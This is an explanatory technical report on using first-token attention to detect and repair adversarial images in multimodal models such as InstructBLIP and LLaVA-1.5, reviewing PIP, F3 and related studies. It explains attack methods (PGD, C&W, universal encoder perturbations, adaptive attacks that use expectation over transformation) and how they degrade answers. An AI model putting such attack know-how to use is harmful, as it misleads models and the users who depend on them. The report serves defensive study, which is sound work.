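# Attention from the first generated token to the image as a sign of adversarial images in multimodal language models

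## What are visual tokens and adversarial images?

A multimodal language model, or multimodal model for short, is a language model that takes an image along with text, such as a photograph and a question about it, and writes an answer. Very small changes to the image can make that answer wrong. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) shows this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The model answers a question about a picture correctly, but gets the same question wrong after changes to the pixels that are too small to see.

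Such failures are easy to produce in bulk. Chen and colleagues also attacked Qwen3.5-4B, a more recent open model, on VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about photographs. The model's score fell from 80.44 out of 100 to 14.58, although the attack changed no pixel value by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the clean score covers the whole test set, while the attacked score covers 500 sampled images and uses the worst of up to five attempts on each. The attacked score is best read as a measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve.

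An image altered in this way is called an adversarial image. An alteration that a person can't see may still leave a detectable trace inside the model. Looking for that trace requires knowing how the model processes an image.

### From pixels to the first word

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a multimodal model into three parts: a vision encoder that turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), a language model that produces text, and a connecting module that lets the language model use the encoder's output.

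LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*) is a good example because it is built from deliberately simple parts. Its vision encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder takes a 336 × 336 pixel image and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. This gives a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, the count in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), with one vector for each patch. The vectors then pass through the encoder's layers, where each patch can take in information from every other. By the end, each vector still has its place in the grid but no longer describes only its original 14 × 14 pixels.

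The connecting module in LLaVA-1.5 is a two-layer perceptron, a small network that converts each vector to the size the language model expects. It outputs one vector for each of the 576 it receives, and these outputs are the visual tokens. The language model receives them in one sequence with the text tokens, which are the word-pieces of the user's question, and processes both in the same way.

A language model generates text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given everything so far, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The first response token is the one it picks right after the image and the question. How much information this token carries depends on the form of the answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a partly trained LLaVA answers a question about the colour of a man's shirt with "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." When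 they add an instruction to use a single word or phrase, it answers "Yellow." The long reply starts with "The", which would fit almost any photograph, while the short reply starts with the colour itself.

### Thirty-two slots or a grid

LLaVA-1.5 is a patch-token model, meaning each of its visual tokens corresponds to a region of the image. Other models of this kind differ mainly in how many tokens they use. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), InternVL3.5 takes images at 448 × 448 pixels and merges each 2 × 2 block of a 32 × 32 grid into one token, producing 256 tokens. The number of visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL varies with the image's dimensions.

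*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead places a Querying Transformer, or Q-Former, between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former has 32 query vectors, which are learned in training and are the same for every image. It updates each vector with information from the other vectors and from the encoder's output, and the vectors from its last layer become the visual tokens. With one common encoder, this reduces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth of the original volume. The number of visual tokens stays at 32 whatever the resolution of the image.

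Much of the work on this subject relies on the successor, InstructBLIP (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023), which feeds the user's question into the Q-Former as well, so that it can extract the visual information the question calls for. Different questions about the same photograph therefore produce different sets of 32 visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, the question never reaches the encoder or the connecting module, so the 576 visual tokens are the same whatever the user asks.

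Comparing the same token across images also means something different in each design. Slot 8 of a Q-Former starts from the same learned vector for every image and has no position in the picture, so we can expect some regularity in it across photographs. Token 8 of a LLaVA-1.5 grid is a patch in the top row, which may show sky in one photograph and a face in the next.

### Attention, layers and heads

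Tokens in the language model influence one another through attention. The model computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the token's own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. Closer matches get larger weights. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, so a token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing.

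A token's attention weights are positive and add up to one across all the tokens it attends to, including text. The weight on a visual token can therefore fall because another visual token or a word of the question receives more.

The language model makes this comparison many times. It has a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below, and every layer has several heads that make the comparison in parallel, each with its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values. Vicuna-7B, the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B and in the version of InstructBLIP used in the earliest experiments on this subject, has 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026) with 32 heads in each. The first response token therefore draws on the image through 1,024 separate sets of attention weights.

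### The optimisation behind an adversarial image

Random noise of the same size rarely does much harm. An adversarial image comes out of a search, and its definition is a constrained optimisation problem. For a clean image $x$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $y$, Chen and colleagues define it as

$$x^{\text{adv}} \in \arg\max_{u}\ \mathcal{L}(u;\,q,\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|u - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

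Here $u$ runs over all valid images, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss, which is large when the model gives the answer $y$ a low probability. The expression $\|u - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Since the formula rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 steps, independently of the others. The question and the model's parameters stay fixed.

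This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an answer and minimises the loss for that answer under the same constraint. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) defines both forms and also allows other measures of size, such as a limit on how many values change. Budgets in the literature run from 2/255 to 32/255. At 32/255, each value may shift by about an eighth of the full scale, and the change may no longer be too small to notice.

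An exact solution is out of reach for networks of this size, so attackers approximate it. Four methods recur:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value a fixed step in the harmful direction, pulls the result back inside the budget, and repeats. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, a paper on detecting adversarial images, take 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
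- The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) replaces the hard limit with a penalty on the distance from the clean image. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, a paper on repairing such images, maximise the loss minus 0.005 times that distance, with no cap on any pixel, so their C&W results have no budget that one could set beside 8/255.
- APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size as the search proceeds.
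- AutoAttack runs a fixed battery of attacks, APGD among them, so that the strength of a test does not hang on the tester's choice of settings.

An attacker can target either the language model's output or the vision encoder's features. The formula above targets the output, so the search runs through the whole model with a particular question and answer. To target the features, the attacker looks for an image whose encoder vectors are as far as possible from those of the clean image, which requires neither a question nor the language model. Zhang and colleagues try both in *PIP* and point out that the encoder is easier to obtain because it is typically a public network such as CLIP.

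### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read answers. Some attackers fall in between and know one component, most often the encoder. Jain and colleagues write that a black-box attacker can either learn from many queries or build the image on a different model and hope that it also misleads the target model. Zhang and colleagues report in *PIP* that images Yinpeng Dong and colleagues made on other models in 2023 misled the image version of ChatGPT-4 about 45% of the time.

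In the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, the attacker knows every parameter of the multimodal model but does not know that a defence will process the image before the model answers. An adaptive attack optimises the image against both the model and its defence. If the defence involves randomness, such as added noise, the adaptive attacker averages the loss over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Adaptive tests provide the strongest evidence about a defence, because a defence can look strong only because the attacker did not know about it.

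### How to score a detector and a repair

Recall is the share of adversarial images that a detector flags as adversarial. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial. Unlike the other two, precision depends on the proportion of adversarial images in the test.

Suppose a detector catches every adversarial image and wrongly flags one clean image in ten. On 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, it raises 1,100 alarms, of which 1,000 are right, so its precision is 91%. On 1,000 clean and 100 adversarial images, it raises 200 alarms and only half are right, so its precision is 50%. In *PIP*, Zhang and colleagues point out this drop in precision. The drop is much larger if attacks are rare. With one adversarial image among 1,000 clean ones, only about one alarm in a hundred would be right. Accuracy, the share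 of all images that the detector classifies correctly, can make a useless detector look good. On the mix of 1,000 clean and 100 adversarial images, a detector that never flags anything is 91% accurate.

A repair should make the model answer correctly again, which is usually measured by the VQA (visual question answering) score. Several people, normally ten, have answered each question. A model's answer earns full credit if at least three of them gave the same one and partial credit if only one or two did, and the average over all questions runs from 0 to 100. In *F3*, Zhang and colleagues start with an InstructBLIP model that scores 75.95 on 1,000 clean images and 24.88 after a C&W attack. A useful repair has to recover much of that loss without lowering the score on clean images. Some experiments test captions instead of answers and report CIDEr, which measures the overlap between a model's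 caption and captions that people wrote, and can exceed 100.

### The claim

This report examines the claim that the attention weights from the first response token to the visual tokens follow different patterns for clean and adversarial images, and that the difference is regular enough for a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Zhang and colleagues first made this claim in *PIP*, presented at the ACM Multimedia conference in Melbourne in October 2024. That paper covered only Q-Former models with 32 slots. A year later, in *F3*, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to patch-token models and from detection to repair.

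## How is the first token's attention to the image measured?

*PIP* and *F3* both use a block of the model's attention weights, but they select and process that block differently. Some of these differences are harmless, while others determine which changes in attention a measurement can detect.

### One head, then all of them

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, a study of where multimodal models direct their attention, give the standard formula for one head. Written out, the weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$ is

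$$a^{(\ell,h)}_{i,j}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{t\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad j\le i .$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The sum in the denominator covers every token up to and including $i$, both text and image.

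To measure attention to the image, choose the token $r$ whose query will be used, take its row of weights and keep only the $M$ entries that fall on visual tokens. Doing this for all $L$ layers and $H$ heads gives the attention tensor

$$A_{\ell,h,m}=a^{(\ell,h)}_{r,\,v_m},$$

where $v_m$ is the position of visual token $m$ in the sequence. The tensor has size $L \times H \times M$, and the entries of one head usually add up to less than one, because the text takes the rest.

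### Which row?

When the model picks the first response token, that token isn't in the sequence yet and has no query. Hugging Face's *Caching*, from the manual of the widely used Transformers library, explains that predicting the next token requires only the query of the last token so far. For the first response token, that is the last token of the prompt. If $r$ is the first response token, its query is therefore used one step later, when the model chooses the second.

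A question on the company's forum, *Understanding attention output from generate method in GPT model*, shows the two steps in a small text-only model. The user gave GPT-2 the four-token prompt "The dog is running" and asked for two more tokens. For each head, the library returned a 4 × 4 table of weights for the first new token and a single row of five weights for the second. According to another thread, *Customizing GenerationMixin to output attentions*, each table has one row per query and one column per key. The last row of the 4 × 4 table therefore belongs to "running", from which GPT-2 predicted the first new token. The row of five belongs to that new token, which attends to the four prompt tokens and to itself.

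Both papers contain wording that fits each row. *PIP* describes a sequence of visual tokens, question tokens and then a start token. It examines attention from "the first token following the start token", which is the first response token and so corresponds to the later row. For other models, it refers to attention when the model generates the first word, which suggests the earlier row. *F3* uses both descriptions within a few sentences.

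The code could show which row each paper used. The abstract of *PIP* links to a GitHub repository, but an attempt to open it failed. *F3* promises to release code but gives no link. The earlier row is simpler to obtain, since a single pass over the image and the prompt produces it, but that doesn't establish which row the papers used.

The choice matters because the two rows use the same visual-token keys but different queries. The keys are the same because a processed token's representation doesn't change when later tokens arrive. With a fixed probe question, the last prompt token is the same word or marker for every image, so any difference in its row between a clean and an adversarial image must come from the image. The first response token is a word the model has just generated, so it can vary between images. If an attack turns "yes" into "no", the query starts from a different word,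 and that alone can change the row.

In the later row, some of the difference between clean and adversarial images could therefore be a by-product of the changed answer. This would be a bigger problem for *F3* than for *PIP*, because *F3* measures attention under the user's own question, whose answer the attacker set out to change. The term first-token attention has to cover both rows because the papers don't make clear which one produced their results.

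### Getting the weights out of the software

A model doesn't normally output its attention weights, but Hugging Face's *発電用ユーティリティ*, the Japanese version of the library's reference page on text generation, describes an option that returns them. For each generated token, the option returns one array per layer, with dimensions for the batch, heads, queries and keys. For the first generated token, a LLaVA-1.5-7B prompt of 650 tokens, 576 of them visual, gives 650 × 650 weights per head, or about 433 million over all 1,024 heads. The first token's attention to the image consists of only 589,824 of these, the entries for visual tokens in the last row of each head's matrix.

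Many installations can't return the attention weights while running at full speed, because they use a fused attention kernel such as FlashAttention. A plain implementation computes all the scores, turns them into weights, stores the weights and uses them to average the values. A fused kernel computes the same average in one operation on the GPU. It works through the keys in blocks and keeps only running totals of the exponentials and the weighted values. The output is the same up to rounding, but the complete table of weights is never stored in memory, so the library can't return it.

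You can get around this by switching to the plain implementation, which is slower and uses more memory, or by saving the keys and the one query of interest and recomputing a single row per head, which takes little compute. Missing weights can also have other causes. In the thread *Attentions are all None*, a user of a compressed 13-billion-parameter language model requested the weights and got empty entries for all 40 layers at all 1,007 steps, although the text looked normal. The reply contained no explanation.

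The measurement is different for encoder-decoder models. In the versions of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP built on the language model FlanT5, an encoder first processes the visual tokens and the question together, and a separate decoder writes the answer. The decoder has self-attention to its own earlier tokens and cross-attention to the encoder's output. Hugging Face lists the two separately, and for these models Zhang and colleagues use the cross-attention at the first generated word.

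These weights are also spread over the image and question tokens, but none of the weight goes to the decoder's own tokens. In FlanT5, the encoder lets each visual position take in information from the question before the decoder attends to that position. In a decoder-only model that receives the image before the question, the visual tokens can't do this because they attend only to earlier tokens. A weight of 0.1 on a visual token therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two designs.

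### How many numbers, and what they line up with

The tensor's size depends mostly on how the model represents the image. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' layer and head counts for each language model. The last column shows the size after keeping only the largest weight across heads for each layer and visual token, as *PIP* does.

| Model | Layers × heads | Visual tokens | Full tensor | After the maximum |
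|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | 24 × 32 | 32 | 24,576 | 768 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | 32 × 32 | 32 | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | 40 × 40 | 32 | 51,200 | 1,280 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 × 32 | 576 | 589,824 | 18,432 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 × 40 | 576 | 921,600 | 23,040 |

A good fit to the training images is weaker evidence of a real difference when there are more numbers per image. The *PIP* classifier learns from 10,000 images, half of them adversarial, with 1,024 numbers per image, so it has about ten times as many images as numbers per image. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, each image would have more numbers than there are images, even after taking the maximum. A linear classifier could then usually separate the training images perfectly however they were labelled, even at random, so only its performance on new images would count as evidence.

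A fixed-length classifier also needs each number to mean roughly the same thing for every image, because it learns one coefficient for "layer 16, token 8" and applies it to all of them. The fixed slots of a Q-Former model suit this requirement. In InstructBLIP, a slot's contents also depend on the question, but asking the same probe question every time removes that variation.

In a patch-token model such as LLaVA-1.5, a coefficient can capture only how the model tends to treat a location, regardless of what the image shows there. One could avoid this by discarding the positions, for instance by sorting the weights within each head or recording only how concentrated they are. But then a shift of attention from one place to another would go undetected whenever the sorted values stayed the same.

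Qwen2.5-VL produces more visual tokens for larger images, so the list of attention weights varies in length, and a classifier trained on one length won't work on another. Resizing every image to a common size would solve this, but it would also change the pixels and might weaken the adversarial perturbation. Averaging the weights over a coarse grid would give a fixed length without changing the image, but it would blur small shifts in attention.

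*F3* largely avoids these problems because it compares an image with a noisy copy of itself. Both have the same dimensions, and token 8 covers the same part of the scene in each.

### One value from many heads

*PIP* takes a maximum over the attention heads, which reduces the data by a factor equal to the number of heads. The paper describes this step in two ways. For a decision tree with 1,024 inputs, Zhang and colleagues take the maximum value along the head dimension. Elsewhere they say that they select only the head with the highest attention, which could mean one head for a whole layer. Both methods give 32 numbers per layer. These can't add up to more than one if they all come from the same head, but they may if each token takes its own maximum, because the numbers can then come from different heads.

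The maximum over heads preserves a strong response in a single head, which an average over 32 heads would dilute, but it can miss large changes in the other heads. Suppose one head gives a visual token a weight of 0.30 and another gives it 0.05. If an attack raises the second weight to 0.25 and doesn't change the first, the maximum stays at 0.30, even though the second head now gives the token five times as much weight.

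In *F3*, Zhang and colleagues use the maximum only in their figures and keep the full tensor in their equations. A change that doesn't show in a figure can therefore still affect the distance the method computes.

### Raw weights, shares and distances

The entries of the tensor show both how much attention the image receives in total and how that attention is spread over the visual tokens. If $a_m$ is one head's raw weight on visual token $m$, the total image weight is $S=\sum_m a_m$, and the renormalised weight is the share $p_m=a_m/S$. The shares add up to one, so they don't show whether the head gave the image 40% of its attention or 4%.

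Two distances are in use. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between the entries of two tensors. Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) compares two sets of shares. For a clean image with raw weights $a_m$ and shares $p_m$, and an altered image with $a'_m$ and $p'_m$, the distances within one head are

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (a_m-a'_m)^2,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_m p_m\ln\frac{p_m}{p'_m}.$$

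KL divergence is zero when the shares are identical. It grows quickly when a token with a large share in the clean image has almost none in the altered one. It isn't symmetric, so swapping the two images can change the result.

The table uses a made-up attention head with four visual tokens to show how the distances differ. On the clean image, the head puts 40% of its attention on the visual tokens and 60% on the text. The other rows show three possible effects of an attack.

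| Image | Raw weights | Total image weight | Renormalised weights | MSE from clean | KL from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention halved | 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.0035 | 0 |
| Attention moved | 0.04, 0.10, 0.06, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.15, 0.50 | 0.0128 | 0.64 |
| Halved and moved | 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.15, 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0.64 |

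KL stays at zero even when the attack halves the head's attention to the image. When attention moves from the first token to the fourth, both distances rise. The KL of 0.64 comes from the two tokens that swapped attention weights: $0.5\ln 5 - 0.1\ln 5 = 0.4\ln 5$.

In the last row, the attack has changed both the total and the spread, yet MSE is lower than when it changed only the spread, because all the weights on the altered image are smaller. A smaller MSE therefore doesn't always mean that the attention pattern is closer to the clean one.

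In *F3*, Zhang and colleagues renormalise the attention weights over the visual tokens, separately in every head and layer, before they compute KL. They do not mention doing this for MSE. If they used raw weights for MSE, only MSE can reflect a change in the total attention to the image, so the two distances differ in what they measure as well as in how they weigh differences.

The MSE values in *F3* are too large to be plain averages, since attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and their average squared difference can't exceed 1. They could be sums. For adversarial images from the C&W attack on InstructBLIP, one table gives an MSE of 10.31 from clean attention. If that is a sum over all 32,768 entries, the typical change is about 0.018 per weight, but the paper doesn't say how the values were scaled. The tables also disagree. The first gives a KL value of 3.39 for these images, while another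 gives an MSE of 16.03 and a KL value of 4.91, although both report the same VQA score of 24.88. A different choice of scale wouldn't explain why both measures differ, so comparisons within one table are safer than comparisons between them.

The choice of distance made little difference to repair. When Zhang and colleagues used each distance to guide *F3*, the VQA scores differed by no more than two points at all ten settings. This is some evidence that *F3* can work without the total image weight, at least on InstructBLIP with C&W attacks. A detector might still benefit from that weight, which renormalising removes.

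### Tokens that draw attention whatever they show

Chen, Li and colleagues found that models often give large weights to parts of the image they are not using, which all these measures would wrongly count as used. They had five multimodal models describe 500 photographs and examined the visual tokens with the logit lens, which treats a token's vector at each layer as the model's final output and reads off the most probable word. For a visual token on a phone in one photograph, the logit lens gave nonsense in the early layers and words such as "phone" after layer 20. For other tokens, it gave the same unrelated word, "kwiet", through most of the layers, yet these tokens received a great deal of attention. Chen and colleagues call them inert tokens.

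In LLaVA-1.5-7B, inert tokens make up about 1% of the visual tokens, or roughly six of the 576, yet about three quarters of them are among the 5% of visual tokens that receive the most attention. They seem to have little effect on the answer, because the model's score on questions about which objects were in a picture barely changed when Chen and colleagues masked them. About 79% of inert tokens lay in the background, compared with 69% of visual tokens picked at random, so their location only partly explains their small effect.

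Inert tokens also cluster at certain positions in the sequence. A classifier on a patch-token model could therefore detect stable patterns at those positions that have little to do with the image content. Chen and colleagues also found inert tokens in MiniGPT-4, which uses a Q-Former and has 32 visual tokens. In a Q-Former model, a token position that attracts heavy attention for every photograph would produce the kind of regular pattern that *PIP* relies on. Whether inert tokens account for any of the regularity in InstructBLIP is unknown.

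Taking the maximum over heads can increase the influence of inert tokens. If one head gives an inert token a weight of 0.30 on every image, the maximum for that token is always at least 0.30, and changes in the other heads stay hidden unless one of them exceeds that value. But a value that is nearly constant on clean images would be a useful warning sign if attacks changed it. Chen and colleagues tested only ordinary photographs, so their experiments don't show whether attacks do.

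Another result from the same work suggests caution about choosing heads by the strength of their attention. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce false statements in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions by strengthening selected heads. The captions were scored on how accurately and completely they named the objects in the picture. The score was 76.7 when the researchers chose the heads with the most attention to non-inert visual tokens, and 65.8 when they counted attention to inert tokens too. *PIP* takes a maximum, which is a different procedure, but it also favours the strongest weights, whether or not they fall on inert tokens.

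## How does this attention differ for adversarial images, and why?

The first evidence came from *PIP*, in which Zhang and colleagues charted the attention weights of InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B and compared the charts by eye. They started with clean photographs to see what normal attention looks like.

### Yes/no questions give the most regular pattern

For the first comparison, they picked 1,000 questions at random from each of three groups in VQAv2: yes/no questions, questions with a numerical answer, and all others. Each question came with its own photograph. They then drew one chart per group for layer 16 of the language model, with a row for each photograph and a column for each visual token. The colour shows the largest attention weight among the 32 heads.

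The yes/no chart was more regular than the other two. "Regular" seems to mean that a given token receives a similar weight across photographs, so each column is roughly one colour. Zhang and colleagues don't quantify this, for example with the variance within each column.

They don't explain the difference either, but it could have two ordinary causes. First, many yes/no questions open with the same few words ("Is there", "Is this"), and because the Q-Former also receives the question, it may produce similar visual tokens for them. Second, if the measured row belongs to the first response token, its query nearly always starts from "yes" or "no" for these questions, while answers to the open questions can begin with many different words.

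The question changed along with the photograph, so the comparison can't separate these causes from a real difference in how the model handles yes/no questions. It would be fairer to ask one counting question, such as "How many clocks are there?", about all 1,000 photographs. The next experiment doesn't have this problem because every image gets the same question.

### Tokens 27 and 28, or token 8

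Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and made two adversarial versions of each. One version attacked the language model's output for the question paired with that photograph, and the other attacked only the vision encoder's features. They then asked the model "Is there a clock?" about the clean photographs and both sets of adversarial images.

In layer 16, the 27th and 28th tokens stood out. The column for the 27th token was mostly black for clean photographs, less black after the attack on the output, and hardly black at all after the attack on the encoder. The 28th token received more attention after either attack than before. Zhang and colleagues don't say in the text whether black means a high or low weight, so the direction of the change is clear only for the 28th token. They report similar differences in other layers.

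The attacks had nothing to do with clocks, but their effect was still detectable when the model was asked the clock question. The change must therefore be in what the language model receives from the image, and can't depend entirely on the attacker's question. The attack on the encoder changed the 27th token more, even though that attack didn't involve the language model.

A year later, Zhang and colleagues examined the same model again in *F3*, using a different kind of chart that shows a single image, with layers on one axis and visual tokens on the other. The model answers the user's own question instead of a fixed probe question, and the main attack is C&W. This time the 8th token stands out, but the paper contradicts itself about how attention to it changes.

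According to Section 3.2, attention to the 8th token increased after the attack. According to Section 3.4, it increased substantially again when the researchers added random noise to the attacked image, which brought it closer to its value for the clean image. These statements, which refer to the same figure, seem to conflict, because if the attack had raised attention above its clean value, the noise would have to lower it to bring it back. They could both be true if they referred to different layers, but neither mentions a layer. An error in one of them seems more likely, so the 8th token can't serve as evidence of a change in either direction until someone repeats the measurement.

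The other examples in *F3* cover a PGD attack, a yes/no question and a counting question. In all three, the attack changed the first word of the answer, from "blue" to "green", "no" to "yes" and "2" to "0". The charts therefore can't show how much of the shift comes from the altered image and how much from the different first word.

The two papers also disagree about which tokens matter, although they use the same model. This is less surprising than the conflict over direction, because a slot's contents depend on the question in InstructBLIP, and the papers used different questions and attacks. Still, the disagreement means that no single token marks an attack in general, even within one model.

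### From changed pixels to changed weights

The structure of a multimodal model explains how a change to the image can reach the attention weights. For a decoder-only model, which receives the image before the question, the path has five steps:

1. The attack changes pixel values across the image, each by a small amount.
2. The vision encoder turns the changed patches into changed vectors, and a change in one patch can spread to the vectors of others.
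3. The connecting module carries the change over into the visual tokens. The language model computes keys and values from these tokens, so both change.
4. The words of the question attend to the image and take in the changed values. This alters their hidden states, the vectors that represent them between layers.
5. The next layer computes queries from those hidden states. Changed queries now meet changed keys, which alters the attention weights again.

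The last two steps repeat in every further layer. To see how large the effect on one weight can be, let $s_m$ be the score of token $m$ before the exponential, that is, $q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}$. If the attack changes the query by $\Delta q$ and the key by $\Delta k_m$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s_m=\frac{q\cdot\Delta k_m+\Delta q\cdot k_m+\Delta q\cdot\Delta k_m}{\sqrt d},$$

and the new weight is

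$$a'_m=\frac{a_m\,e^{\Delta s_m}}{\sum_t a_t\,e^{\Delta s_t}},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens that the query attends to, text included. If every score rises by the same amount, the weights stay as they were. If only one score rises, that token gains at the expense of all the others. A token with a weight of 0.05 goes to about 0.13 when its score rises by 1, and to about 0.51 when it rises by 3. Because of the exponential, a moderate change in one key can pull half of a head's attention to a single token.

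In the first layer of the language model, the vector of a text token depends only on the word, because no information from the image has reached it yet. If the word stays the same, $\Delta q$ is zero there, and any shift in attention comes entirely from the keys. From the second layer on, both queries and keys contribute. If the first response word changes, its query differs from the first layer on.

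An attack can also change the answer without changing the attention weights, because the result depends on the value vectors too. A shift in attention is a natural side effect of changed visual tokens, so it doesn't prove that the shift caused the wrong answer. The repair experiments in *F3* are relevant here because they try to restore the attention and then check the answer.

### An attack on the encoder alone

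The attacker doesn't need to know the language model for any of these five steps. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studies this case in detail. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that harms the model's answers on almost any image. The one in this paper changes each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range and is designed only to disturb the encoder's internal features. Making it requires neither a question nor the language model.

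Kim and colleagues tested whether the disturbance reached the language model by comparing its hidden state at the last position of the prompt with and without the perturbation. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. On VQAv2 questions with LLaVA-1.5, the similarity stayed at 0.996 when the perturbation targeted some parts of the encoder, but fell to 0.40 when it targeted the value vectors in the encoder's middle layers. Targeting the same vectors lowered the similarity only to 0.90 in InstructBLIP and 0.93 in Qwen2.5-VL.

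Kim and colleagues measured the hidden state after the final layer, which determines the first response word but is not used to compute attention queries. That state builds on the states from lower layers at the same position, which are used to compute queries. The queries therefore very likely change too, although the measurement does not show this directly.

They also compared attention maps for clean and perturbed images in five models: LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2.5-VL. In all five, the perturbation blurred or rearranged the pattern. Attention often shifted from tokens that had received a lot of it to tokens that had received little. Attention to the text tokens also changed, although the text was the same. That fits the path above, because the text tokens take in information from the image and any weight lost by one token has to go to others.

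The same perturbation disrupted both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which have different language models but the same type of encoder. The language model's weakness to this attack therefore comes largely from the encoder.

These maps are limited evidence about first-token attention. They show attention from every token to every earlier token without singling out the first response token, and Kim and colleagues describe the differences in words but give no measure of their size. The direct observation for the first token is still the *PIP* chart for encoder attacks, which covers one model.

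The perturbation also severely degraded some models' answers. LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 score dropped from 80.0 to 0.3, and the model often repeated meaningless phrases. The scores of InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL fell less, from 75.6 to 46.8 and from 78.8 to 42.8. A collapse like LLaVA-1.5's could blur attention far more than an attack that swaps one sensible answer for another.

The blur might originate in the CLIP encoder. In one of its late layers, the perturbation made the value vectors look much the same for every photograph, and charts of them show vertical stripes. A stripe means that the same entry is large or small for every token in the image. If the visual tokens are nearly alike, their keys will be too, so their scores will be nearly equal and attention will spread evenly over them. That would produce the blur, but this explanation is inferred from the charts, and Kim and colleagues didn't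 test it.

### Why a three-pixel shift helps

A small change in pixels may have a large effect on attention because the difference it causes grows inside the model. In *SmoothShift*, Chen and colleagues compared the vectors for clean and adversarial images token by token, at each layer of the vision encoder and the language model. The vectors grew further apart from layer to layer in the encoder, and the gap persisted in the language model. This supports the early steps of the path from pixels to attention, although the comparison measures how similar the vectors are and doesn't measure attention directly.

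They also found that attacks work better with more iterations and finer steps, so precise tuning seems to account for much of their strength. To find out what the tuning depends on, they shifted the whole image by a few pixels, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the opposite edge. This shift changes each pixel's position but keeps its value.

A shift of 14 pixels is exactly one patch width in LLaVA-1.5, so it moves each patch one place along without changing the pixels inside it. A horizontal shift of three pixels changes the contents of every patch, because each patch keeps only 11 of its 14 columns and gets the other three from its neighbour.

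In Chen and colleagues' example, the three-pixel shift restored the correct answer, but the 14-pixel shift did not. The smaller shift also brought the vectors closer to those of the clean image. The same pattern appeared in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Most shifts made the attacks much weaker, but shifts of one or two patch widths helped much less. Accuracy on clean images changed comparatively little.

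In Chen and colleagues' tests, spatial changes alone (shifting, rotating or rescaling the image) recovered most of the score lost to an attack. With a budget of 4/255, the attack cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's VQAv2 score from 76.40 on clean images to 30.34, and the spatial changes raised it to 66.70. Attackers can adapt to some extent. Attacks that took a particular shift into account worked best when the model received images with that same shift, and were generally weaker with other shifts.

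These experiments are interventions, so they establish more than comparisons of attention maps do. They show that an attack depends on exactly how the patch grid divides the perturbation. Chen and colleagues also propose that the perturbation exploits a precise "coupling" between the pixels within a patch and the model's computation. The results fit this hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations.

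The experiments provide only suggestive evidence about attention. Chen and colleagues show one example in which their full defence, which also smooths the image, returned attention to the relevant part of the picture and corrected the answer. If the tuning within patches also causes the change in first-token attention, shifting the image by three pixels should bring that attention back towards normal, and shifting it by 14 pixels should do much less. One could test this with the same images and a fixed probe question.

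### One signature or several?

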